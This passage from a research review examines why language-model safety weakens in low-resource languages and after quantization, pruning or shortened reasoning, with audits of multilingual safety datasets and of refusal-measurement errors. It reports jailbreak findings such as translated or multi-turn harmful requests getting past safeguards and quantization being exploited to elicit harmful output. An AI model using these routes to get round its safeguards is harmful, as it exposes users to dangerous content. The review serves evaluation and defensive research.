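| Fine-tuned on good answers in all the languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, followed by RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, 33% of the model's answers in high-resource languages and 25% in low-resource ones were relevant, and most of the relevant answers in both groups were harmful. Safety training created most of the gap between the groups because it worked better in high-resource languages, even when the training data included low-resource ones. Shen and colleagues therefore blame pretraining, in which the model saw too little text in the low-resource languages to learn them well. Poor translation is another possible cause, since they translated the training examples with a fairly small model. Their RLHF stage also undid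 part of the improvement from fine-tuning, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

The amount of training text in each language explains only part of the variation in XSafety's results. OpenAI has not published the mix of languages in ChatGPT's training data, but Bengali made up less than 0.01% of the data for its predecessor, GPT-3, which fits ChatGPT's poor result in Bengali. French made up 1.82% of GPT-3's data and Arabic 0.03%, yet ChatGPT gave more unsafe answers in French (13.7%) than in Arabic (9.2%).

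A model may also understand a request in another language without applying what it learned in English. When Wenxuan Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to think in English before replying in the user's language, its rate of unsafe replies across four languages and three categories fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. The rate fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian, but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. *MPO* (2025) found that three models preferred safe answers to unsafe ones less strongly in lower-resource languages.

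*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviews 50 studies and describes further causes. Models often split words in less common languages into many small fragments, which makes the words' meanings harder to learn. One study in the review found that refusals in different languages share a pattern of internal activity. If so, a model may already have the means to refuse in Hausa, but a harmful request in Hausa may fail to trigger it.

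The review also describes two ways that efforts to improve a multilingual model can make it less safe. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken its refusals even if all the new text is harmless. A team that adapts a model to an African language could therefore make it less safe and not notice if it tested only fluency. Another study used distillation to copy refusals from a stronger model into multilingual ones. This raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points when the training data included ambiguous refusals, and filtering those out reduced the harm.

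Companies often run separate filters on requests and answers, so the weaker results outside English may come from the model, the filters or both. The Frontier Model Forum says the cause remains unclear and recommends testing the model and the filters separately.

### The language of safety papers

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 300 papers for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, excluded 28% as unrelated to the subject, and sorted the rest by the languages they covered.

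| Year | English only | Other papers | Share English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |
| Total | 169 | 49 | 78% |

English-only safety papers outnumbered papers on other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, which Yong and colleagues present as a widening gap. But the share of English-only papers shows no clear trend, and the first three years contain too few papers to establish one. Research on other languages grew about as fast as research on English but stayed far smaller, much as in language processing generally.

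About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so readers could easily assume the results applied to every language. Papers on several languages often reported only an average, which can also mislead readers about individual languages. For example, Vicuna's average of 33.4% in XSafety hides its 9.4% in French and 81.6% in Bengali.

*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, found that these were also mostly in English and called the shortage of other languages the most apparent gap.

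### What a claim of many languages can hide

By 2026 researchers had released many more multilingual tests. Lemofouet and colleagues list several that cover 10 to 17 languages, as well as tests built for Southeast Asia, South Asia and Kazakhstan. Fewer tests covered African languages. An audit from August 2026 shows that the number of languages in a test is a poor guide to the data for each one.

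Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, which they chose to represent low-, middle- and high-resource languages. They assessed each language's part of a resource separately, for a total of 25 "slices", and then compared the papers' descriptions with the published files.

One resource covers ten African languages. Hausa and Swahili went through the same translation process, and the results were scored automatically, with 70 as the minimum acceptable score.

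| Material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |
| Policy documents | 66.37 | 93.30 |

The researchers released the Hausa policy documents even though these had failed their own test. For each language, one native speaker had checked 20 pairs of texts. They took equal care with both languages, but a developer who relied on the general description would not know about the failure.

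Other weaknesses were just as hard to see from a summary:

- A paper described 986 Hausa test items, but the public release contained 300.
- A set of offensive Hausa tweets never appeared, although its online repository advertised 17,150 of them.
- Four Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets, so a model tested on two of them has not faced two independent tests.
- Only 6 of the 25 slices reported how well human annotators agreed on that language's labels.

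In one test, models refused about 90% of requests in English and 40% in Hausa. The test used only 14 requests per language, which one person wrote and no native speaker reviewed. It is plausible that models refuse less often in Hausa, but with so little data, the size of the difference is uncertain.

Onuoha and colleagues also looked for text originally written in each language on six kinds of harm: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They found such text for four kinds in French, four in Swahili and two in Hausa. They found none in Swahili or Hausa on self-harm or sexual content, where people often use local euphemisms that a translated test would miss. For Hausa, they found no self-harm data even in translation.

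How well resourced a language was did not fully explain which topics its data covered or how well its annotators agreed. Swahili had original data on political misinformation because researchers had collected tweets around an election, while French had none. In the datasets that reported agreement, Hausa annotators agreed with each other more than Swahili annotators did.

In the audit, only one person rated each slice, the search was not exhaustive, and the three languages cannot represent the thousands in use. But anyone can check its most useful findings, such as the number of items in a release, without relying on those ratings.

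### How translation distorts a test

Many multilingual tests are translated from English, and a safety-trained translation model may refuse to translate a harmful request or may soften it. If researchers then drop the failed translations, they could remove the most harmful requests and make the tested model look safer than it is.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, recorded such failures while translating seven English test sets into 11 languages. In two of the sets, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed at first, some because messages were missing. Repeated attempts reduced the failures to four. In a later check, 1.2% of the translations examined were still in English even though they had passed the format tests. These untranslated items would also make a model look safer if its refusals work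 best in English.

They then tested two small open models and found opposite errors outside English. Llama 3.1 refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen 2.5 refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages. A test that used only harmful requests would miss Qwen 2.5's error.

Another difficulty is that most multilingual tests score only whether a model refuses, and basic language errors can confuse the result (*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, 2026). In Shen and colleagues' test, 24% of GPT-4's answers in Hausa were irrelevant. The harmful rate was 32% when those answers were excluded and about 24% when they were included. The lower figure describes how often a user would have received harmful content, but it counts GPT-4's failures to understand as safe answers.

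Automatic judges add errors that vary by language. On ChatGPT's answers in XSafety, the judge agreed with human annotators 94.8% of the time in English and about 86% in Hindi and Russian. Translating an English test also cannot add harms that the original never covered, such as stereotypes about local ethnic groups.

### Newer models and developers' reports

Developers have fixed at least part of the problem. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of Swahili attack requests. A 2026 retest by Marx and Dunaiski found that newer commercial models largely withstood translated requests sent as a single message. Attacks spread over several messages still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

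Onuoha and colleagues link this remaining weakness to the lack of original Hausa and Swahili conversations for training and testing, but accept that they cannot show cause and effect. Their explanation is doubtful because they also report that such attacks worked about as well in English, which has far more data. The weakness may be a general one that better data in African languages would not remove.

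Developers' published results make it hard to check safety in individual languages. Yong and colleagues found that only 5 of 24 developers' reports covered multilingual safety work. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, from October 2025, gives results by language for a model designed to classify content under a written policy. The larger version, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 84.4% in French and 80.2% in Bengali. But these scores come from a test of general knowledge, and OpenAI notes that they do not directly measure how well the model applies a policy.

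Anthropic studied more than 300,000 conversations from May 2026 in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. According to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, Claude emphasised different values in different languages and, for example, was warmer in Arabic. This is evidence that a model's behaviour varies with language, but warmth is weak evidence of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

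The Frontier Model Forum says that public benchmarks for the most serious dangers (advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) are especially concentrated in English. Tests in other languages need people who know both the language and the weapons science, and translating the tests gives more people access to dangerous details.

### What moved the field

Public failures drew attention to the problem as early as 2023, when Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues reported that harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. From 2023 to 2024, safety papers that covered languages other than English rose from 8 to 35, but English-only papers rose slightly faster, from 26 to 118. The failures therefore did not visibly shift research toward other languages. They may have prompted developers to stop single translated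 messages from getting past safeguards, although improvements in the models' general language skills could also have reduced this weakness.

People who worked in both areas produced some of the most useful data. Beyza Ermis, Marzieh Fadaee and Julia Kreutzer, who co-wrote the 2025 survey with Yong, and Sara Hooker, who led the study of pruned image classifiers, all helped build a set of harmful requests written by native speakers and labelled as local or global harms. In the audit, the set's roughly 900 French requests cover four of the six kinds of harm. The same four researchers later co-wrote *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from the AI company Cohere.

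Shared datasets have the clearest record of helping. XSafety could build on a Chinese benchmark because the benchmark's licence allowed reuse, and Marx and Dunaiski could measure progress because the 2023 Swahili requests were still available. Their retest used only some of those requests and a single translator, so it is better evidence that the models improved than of how much they improved.

Governments began joint testing later, and it contributed mainly to methods. Singapore led an exercise with partners including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automatic ratings differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The partners could draw on native speakers in many countries, which a single research team would struggle to do. Singapore also brought together more than 350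 people from nine Asian countries, who elicited over 1,000 stereotyped answers in regional languages. This second exercise showed that the problem exists but did not measure how often ordinary users would encounter it.

*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* tested five models in the EU's 24 official languages and proposed making multilingual assessments mandatory. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for tests in under-represented languages. AILuminate, a shared safety test from MLCommons, covered English, French and Chinese by July 2026, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned.

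## Compressed language models and safety, 2022 to 2026

Many people who run an open language model on their own computer use a compressed copy, because the original needs more memory than the computer has. Practical methods for quantizing large language models to 8 and 4 bits appeared in 2022, and the first broad study of their effect on safety came out in March 2024. That delay was short compared with the one for pruned image classifiers. Later studies found different amounts of harm from compression, partly because they measured it in different ways.

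### Rounding a weight to four bits

Language models normally store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization can reduce this to four bits, which can represent only 16 values, so the quantization program divides the weights into small groups, often of 64, and gives each group its own step size. It then rounds each weight to a whole number of steps.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.70. With four bits, the program uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so the step is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. With three bits, it can use only −3 to 3, so the step is about 0.23.

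| Original weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −0.331 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the first weight were 2.80, the 4-bit step would be 0.40 and the last two weights would both round to zero. Storing the step sizes adds about a quarter of a bit per weight, so 4-bit rounding shrinks a model with 13 billion weights from 26 gigabytes to about 7.

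Quantization methods differ in how they limit rounding errors. GPTQ adjusts weights layer by layer to compensate for the errors. AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for typical inputs so that rounding affects them less. Both need a small sample of calibration text. Models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models at home, come in versions from 8 bits per weight down to 2.

### Perplexity and knowledge tests

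Compression researchers have mostly judged their methods by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If p₁, …, p_N are the probabilities that the model gives to the N words that actually follow, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/5 has a perplexity of 5. It is convenient because its logarithm is the loss that training minimises, and a computer can calculate it from any text without anyone having to judge answers. Multiple-choice tests of knowledge are almost as easy to run.

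Perplexity is an average, so a large change in the probability of a few words barely affects it. If quantization cuts the probability of 10 words in a 10,000-word test text to a tenth of what it was, perplexity rises by only 0.2%. Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the first few words of its answer.

In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) argue that the field has in effect optimised for knowledge tests, because designers of compression methods validate their methods on those tests. *LLMCBench* (2024), a benchmark for compression methods, noted that comparisons of such methods left out trustworthiness, and added a track for it. The track covers robustness and truthfulness but not refusals.

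### A first broad test

In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues ran the DecodingTrust tests on compressed versions of three models with 13 billion weights: Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. They used two quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and three pruning methods that removed half the weights. The team included pruning specialists and some of the researchers who had built DecodingTrust.

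At 8 bits, no score fell by 3 points or more out of 100. At 4 bits, Llama 2 Chat lost at most 5 points on any of the eight kinds of test. Pruning lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three of them.

At 3 bits, quantization with AWQ lowered the model's knowledge score by about 3 points and its fairness score by about 10. GPTQ lowered the knowledge score by about 8 points, but robustness to unusual inputs by about 30 and the toxicity score by about 50. The GPTQ model had apparently stopped following instructions, including the instruction to avoid toxic content.

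Some scores improved after compression, including Llama 2 Chat's ethics score, which rose from 54.1 to 76.3 under 4-bit GPTQ. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that moderate quantization can bring out hidden abilities. Much of the gain came from a test of whether the model recognises immoral actions despite misleading wording. As with RLHF, the model may simply have become more likely to call any action wrong.

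The study suggests that 4-bit quantization is fairly harmless for these models, but some 4-bit GPTQ scores varied by more than 5 points depending on the random sample of calibration data, so results from one compressed copy cannot be assumed to hold for another. DecodingTrust also does not measure how often a model refuses plainly harmful requests, and later studies found the largest losses in such refusals.

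### Answers that flip while the average stays the same

Early studies disagreed on whether quantization reduces social bias, increases it or leaves it unchanged. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) offer an explanation in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They quantized ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, in five ways each and compared 5.1 million answers on 13 sets of questions.

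After compression, average bias scores changed significantly in only 11.4% of comparisons, and bias rose about as often as it fell. But many answers changed even where the average did not. On one set of conversations, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. On two sets of fixed-choice questions, 13% to 14% of answers changed.

Suppose a model gives biased answers to 200 of 1,000 questions. If quantization makes 100 of those answers unbiased and 100 previously unbiased answers biased, the bias score stays at 20% even though a fifth of the answers have changed.

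The 21% figure is less certain than the other two because it relies on an automatic classifier. On some of the sets that Hua and colleagues checked, only 40% to 55% of the changes the classifier flagged were real.

Quantization flipped between 10% and 20% of the answers the original model had been least sure of, compared with under 2% of its confident answers on most sets. The model had therefore been nearly undecided on many of the answers that flipped, so a flip is weak evidence that quantization damaged anything the model had reliably learned, though it still matters to an auditor who has approved particular answers.

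Average scores changed in about 2% of cases at 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% at 4 bits. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Effects on particular groups could be much larger than the average. Over all the models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1% and those about men rose by 1.6%, but in single quantized models the extremes were a fall of 14.1% for short people and a rise of 18.6% for men. The paper describes this as a spread of up to 33 points within the same model, but the two figures come from different models, with 14 billion and 0.5 billion weights. They are also the most extreme of many comparisons, so some of their size is probably due to chance.

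### Pruning, quantization and distillation side by side

Von Rad and colleagues compared all three kinds of compression on the same two models, using TrustLLM's tests for safety and fairness. In the table, 100 means the compressed model scored as well as the original. The two models were distilled with different methods.

| Compression | Llama 3.1 8B: knowledge | Safety | Fairness | Qwen 2.5 7B: knowledge | Safety | Fairness |
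|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 102.6 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 84.4 | 77.5 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97.2 | 101.9 | 70.0 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 67.0 |
| Wanda, half pruned | 83.7 | 100.7 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 76.7 | 58.2 |
| SparseGPT, half pruned | 85.5 | 100.9 | 70.9 | 93.4 | 78.3 | 67.1 |
| Distillation | 95.1 | 84.2 | 75.2 | 91.9 | 71.9 | 124.1 |

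AWQ and GPTQ preserved knowledge equally well, so comparing them on knowledge alone would not reveal that GPTQ kept much less of both models' safety. The pruned Llama models clearly lost knowledge but lost no safety.

Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the correlation between performance kept and safety kept was −0.04, and the paper concludes that performance does not predict safety. But with only 17 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45, and all 17 come from two models. The AWQ and GPTQ rows are better evidence because they show the failure directly.

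Compression also did more damage outside English. GPTQ left Llama's score on an English knowledge test unchanged at 61.4% but lowered its average over 14 languages from 56.0% to 49.3%. Scores did not consistently fall more in low-resource languages than in the others.

### Good quality, fewer refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar tested whether good answers are enough reason to approve a quantized model. The paper compared 51 model-format pairs, built from six models with up to about 7 billion weights. It classed a version as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, all 4-bit, met this definition.

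| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

"Quality" here is BERTScore, a measure of how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so an 8-point rise does not necessarily mean a better model. But a developer who relied on this score would have approved all seven.

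The measured losses depend on how refusals are counted. When an AI judge classified the answers, the largest changes were 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, less than the largest falls in the table. The table's figures therefore seem to come from matching standard refusal phrases. Kadadekar also classed a 3-bit GGUF version as a hidden danger for losing 13.6 points, although under the AI judge no GGUF version of that type changed by more than 8.2 points. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of a sample of 11,470 answers, but no person checked them.

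Counting artefacts alone cannot explain the large losses for AWQ and GPTQ. 4-bit storage does not generally cause such losses either. In the most common 4-bit GGUF format, judged refusals changed by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models.

Kadadekar also noticed that versions with fewer refusals tended to lose their standard opening phrases. An index based on this pattern flagged all ten of the hidden or nearly hidden dangers and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized versions. The index still needs to be tested on new models, because Kadadekar built it from these same results.

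### Stereotypes or guesses?

Two studies by Plawan Kumar Rath and Rahul Maliakkal used 12,148 questions that give too little information to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown". For example, the model might read a story about two people of different ages and have to say which of them was forgetful.

The first study, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), asked each question five times. It then took the questions on which the original model never gave a stereotypical answer and counted how many drew at least one after quantization.

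| Model | Newly stereotyped, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

The very low rates at 8 bits suggest that random variation between answers explains little of the increase. But the claim that ordinary metrics miss the problem is overstated. The abstract says perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but this is true only of Mistral. At 3 bits, where most of the new stereotypes appeared, perplexity rose by 10% to 83%, which most developers would have taken as a warning.

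Quantization also seems to have mainly made the models guess more often, rather than bring back stereotypes. On average, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at full precision to 63.1% at 3 bits. Stereotypical answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and answers naming the person who does not fit the stereotype rose by almost the same amount, from about 6% to 13%. A guess about who was forgetful is still a mistake and can harm someone.

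*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tests pruned models on the same questions. Wanda, one of the three pruning methods it tests, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights.

| Model | Stereotypical answers, original | Half pruned | 70% pruned | Rise in perplexity, half pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
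| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 46.5% | 657% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 62.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 27.6% | 337% |

Pruning half of the Mistral model hardly changed its perplexity but nearly doubled its stereotypical answers to more than half of the total, far above the third that guessing would produce. Rath and Maliakkal draw a general "smart pruning paradox" from this result, although the other two models showed no increase at that level of pruning.

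The paper's other main finding is that, at 70% pruning, 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions drew stereotyped answers. Gemma had the highest rate, but its answers were split almost evenly between the three options (33.2%, 33.7% and 33.1%). A model that had lost the ability to answer would produce the same split, and Gemma's perplexity had risen more than sevenfold.

Developers have little reason to accept even a small risk from pruning scattered weights. It saved no storage or time on the hardware that Rath and Maliakkal used, and von Rad and colleagues found that it left model size unchanged and increased speed by only about 2%.

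### Shorter reasoning

Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tried shortening the chains to save computation. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found that this can have similar side effects. After training with a method called L1, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 58.8% of 400 harmful requests, down from 68.8%, while its accuracy on a test in 29 languages rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. Adding "Be concise." to the instructions instead lowered the safety figure to 63.0%, and a training method that Zeng and colleagues designed to preserve safety lowered it to 65.0%.

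### How an error in the test can look like an effect

All these studies compare scores before and after compression and attribute the difference to compression. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, November 2026) examines how much of that difference can come from the test itself.

Let π be the true share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A detector recognises a share s of the real refusals (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over a share c of the other answers (its specificity). The refusal rate it reports is

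m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π),

where the second term is the false alarms. Write f for the full-precision model and q for the quantized one. The measured change is

m_q − m_f = s_qπ_q − s_fπ_f + (1 − c_q)(1 − π_q) − (1 − c_f)(1 − π_f).

Adding and subtracting s_fπ_q and (1 − c_f)(1 − π_q) separates the change in the model from the change in the detector's errors:

m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q).

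The first term is the true change multiplied by a number that is at most 1. If the detector is better than chance, this multiplication can shrink a change but cannot create or reverse one. The other two terms are zero if the detector makes errors at the same rates on both models, but they may not be zero if quantization changes how a model phrases its refusals.

The figures below are invented, with a specificity of 90% throughout.

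| True refusal rate | Sensitivity | Measured change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% → 56% | 80% → 80% | −2.8 |
| 60% → 56% | 80% → 75% | −5.6 |
| 60% → 60% | 80% → 75% | −3.0 |
| 60% → 56% | 80% → 90% | +2.8 |

In the third row, the detector indicates a loss of safety that did not occur, and in the last row it indicates a gain although the model became less safe. Averaging over more requests would not help, because the errors are systematic.

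### Refusals counted by people

Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, each at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit (NF4) precision. They gave every version the same 520 harmful requests. Their first refusal detector, a type common in such studies, searched the first 200 characters of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot".

The original detector missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe and refusals that came after a long preamble. In a sample of 90 answers that deliberately included such cases, it found only a third of the refusals. A corrected detector found 80%.

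Two people labelled these answers and ten others. The researchers then sorted all 12,480 answers to the harmful requests into four groups, according to whether the corrected detector found a refusal and whether an AI classifier classified the answer as safe. They used the human labels to work out the share of real refusals and of harmful answers in each group, then applied those shares to the group sizes at each precision to get the totals.

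At 4 bits, refusals fell by 4.7 points according to the corrected detector and by an estimated 3.6 points based on human labels, while harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. For every 1,000 harmful requests, the detector counted 47 fewer refusals. Of those 47 responses, about 26 had become harmful answers, 10 had become answers that neither refused nor helped, and 11 were still refusals that the detector had missed.

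Using another AI classifier, WildGuard, the researchers estimated that harmful answers rose by 3.9 points. When they used WildGuard to form the groups, the estimate based on human labels was 3.0 points. Harmful compliance therefore rose by roughly half to two-thirds as much as the keyword count suggests.

The published range of 1.7 to 3.5 points understates the uncertainty in the 2.6-point rise. The method assumes that within each group, the share of harmful answers is the same before and after quantization. A share 2.6 points lower at 4 bits would eliminate the rise, and one 2.6 points higher would double it. The labelled answers are consistent with a difference anywhere from −23 to +31 points, so they are too imprecise to test the assumption. The two annotators also agreed only fairly well before they discussed their labels.

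The change varied widely between models. In the corrected detector's counts, refusals fell significantly in four of the eight models and changed by 1.2 points or less in the other four. Refusals fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B, which accounts for about half of the average change. At 8 bits, refusals rose slightly on average.

Compression also changed how often models refused harmless requests. The average refusal rate rose only slightly, from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another.

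### One model, four results

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because the result can depend on the format, as it did in HELM. Cloze scoring rates each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to its words, while in lettered scoring the model is given all the answers together and picks a letter. The table shows how 4-bit quantization affected SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on 2,000 questions from HaluEval, in which a model must choose between a correct and an invented answer.

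| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Cloze, average over the words in the answer | +9.8 |
| Cloze, total over the words | +0.8 |
| Lettered, averaged over both orders of the answers | −7.3 |
| Lettered, original order | −13.6 |

All of these changes except the second are statistically significant, so a researcher could report either a clear gain or a clear loss from the same model and questions.

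This is partly because small models often choose answers by position. In the original HaluEval order, the correct answer always comes first. With lettered scoring, the smallest model scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% with the order reversed. Quantization to 4 bits changed the preference for the first position in all eight models, raising it in five and lowering it in three. These shifts would appear as changes in accuracy on a lettered test.

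Over 64 comparisons, the changes measured by the two kinds of scoring had a correlation of only 0.10, although random noise would have limited it to about 0.77. Averaging over every order of the answers hardly raised the correlation, so position is not the whole explanation. Abbas and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for small models, and trusting an effect only if several versions of the measurement agree. Of ten changes that were significant under the usual version, one was also significant in the same direction under both of the others.

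Programs process questions in batches, and with the 8-bit method LLM.int8(), regrouping the questions changed 0.8% to 6.4% of answers. In two of six models, this was more than quantization itself had changed. Regrouping has this effect because the method also rounds the model's intermediate results to 8 bits. The 4-bit format leaves these results at 16 bits and was almost unaffected. The formats that Hua and colleagues tested should also be almost unaffected, so the flips they found probably have another cause.

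### Why results for 4-bit models disagree

Several results suggest that 4-bit quantization has little effect on safety. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hari Prasad and Ritam Pal that found little effect in most models and larger effects from the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The table compares this section's main results for 4-bit models.

| Study | Format | Models | Result |
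|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | AWQ, GPTQ | Llama 2 Chat 13B | At most 5 points lost on any trust score |
| von Rad and colleagues | AWQ | Two, 7B and 8B | 93% and 98% of safety kept |
| von Rad and colleagues | GPTQ | Two, 7B and 8B | 87% and 84% of safety kept |
| Kadadekar | AWQ, GPTQ | 7 of 11 versions | Refusals 12 to 68 points lower |
| Kadadekar | GGUF | Six, up to 7B | Judged refusals changed by at most 2.7 points |
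| Abbas and colleagues | NF4 | Eight, under 2B | Refusals 3.6 points lower on average |

The quantization format explains part of the disagreement. GPTQ preserved less safety than AWQ when the same researchers tested both on the same models, and GGUF changed refusals far less than either. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by more than 60 points with AWQ and GPTQ in one study, but by only 0.4 points with NF4 in another. The studies also counted refusals differently and used different test settings, so the format may not account for the entire difference, but "4-bit" is too broad a category for a safety claim.

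Overall, the evidence indicates that models quantized to 4 bits usually lose a modest share of their refusals, though particular versions lose many more. Results are mostly reassuring at 8 bits and mostly bad at 3 bits. Kadadekar also cites work showing that someone can deliberately exploit quantization to bring out harmful behaviour that the full-precision model does not show.

### How far the findings reach

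The largest model in any of these tests of safety or bias after quantization or pruning had 14 billion weights. Von Rad and colleagues included models with 70 billion, but measured only their performance, which generally declined less in larger models. Safety may not follow the same pattern, since Hua and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. Kadadekar warns against applying the refusal results to models with 13 billion weights or more.

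Small models are still important because they are the ones people run on phones and laptops, often without the filters that a company can place around its own service. The tests were also mostly in English and used single requests, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or about languages in which refusals were already weaker.

None of these studies tested a model that a company serves commercially, so they don't show how much quantization affects the safety of the most widely used chatbots. If a company runs its safety tests on the compressed version that customers use, the results already include any effect of compression. An outsider could measure that effect only if the company offered both versions or said when it switched between them.
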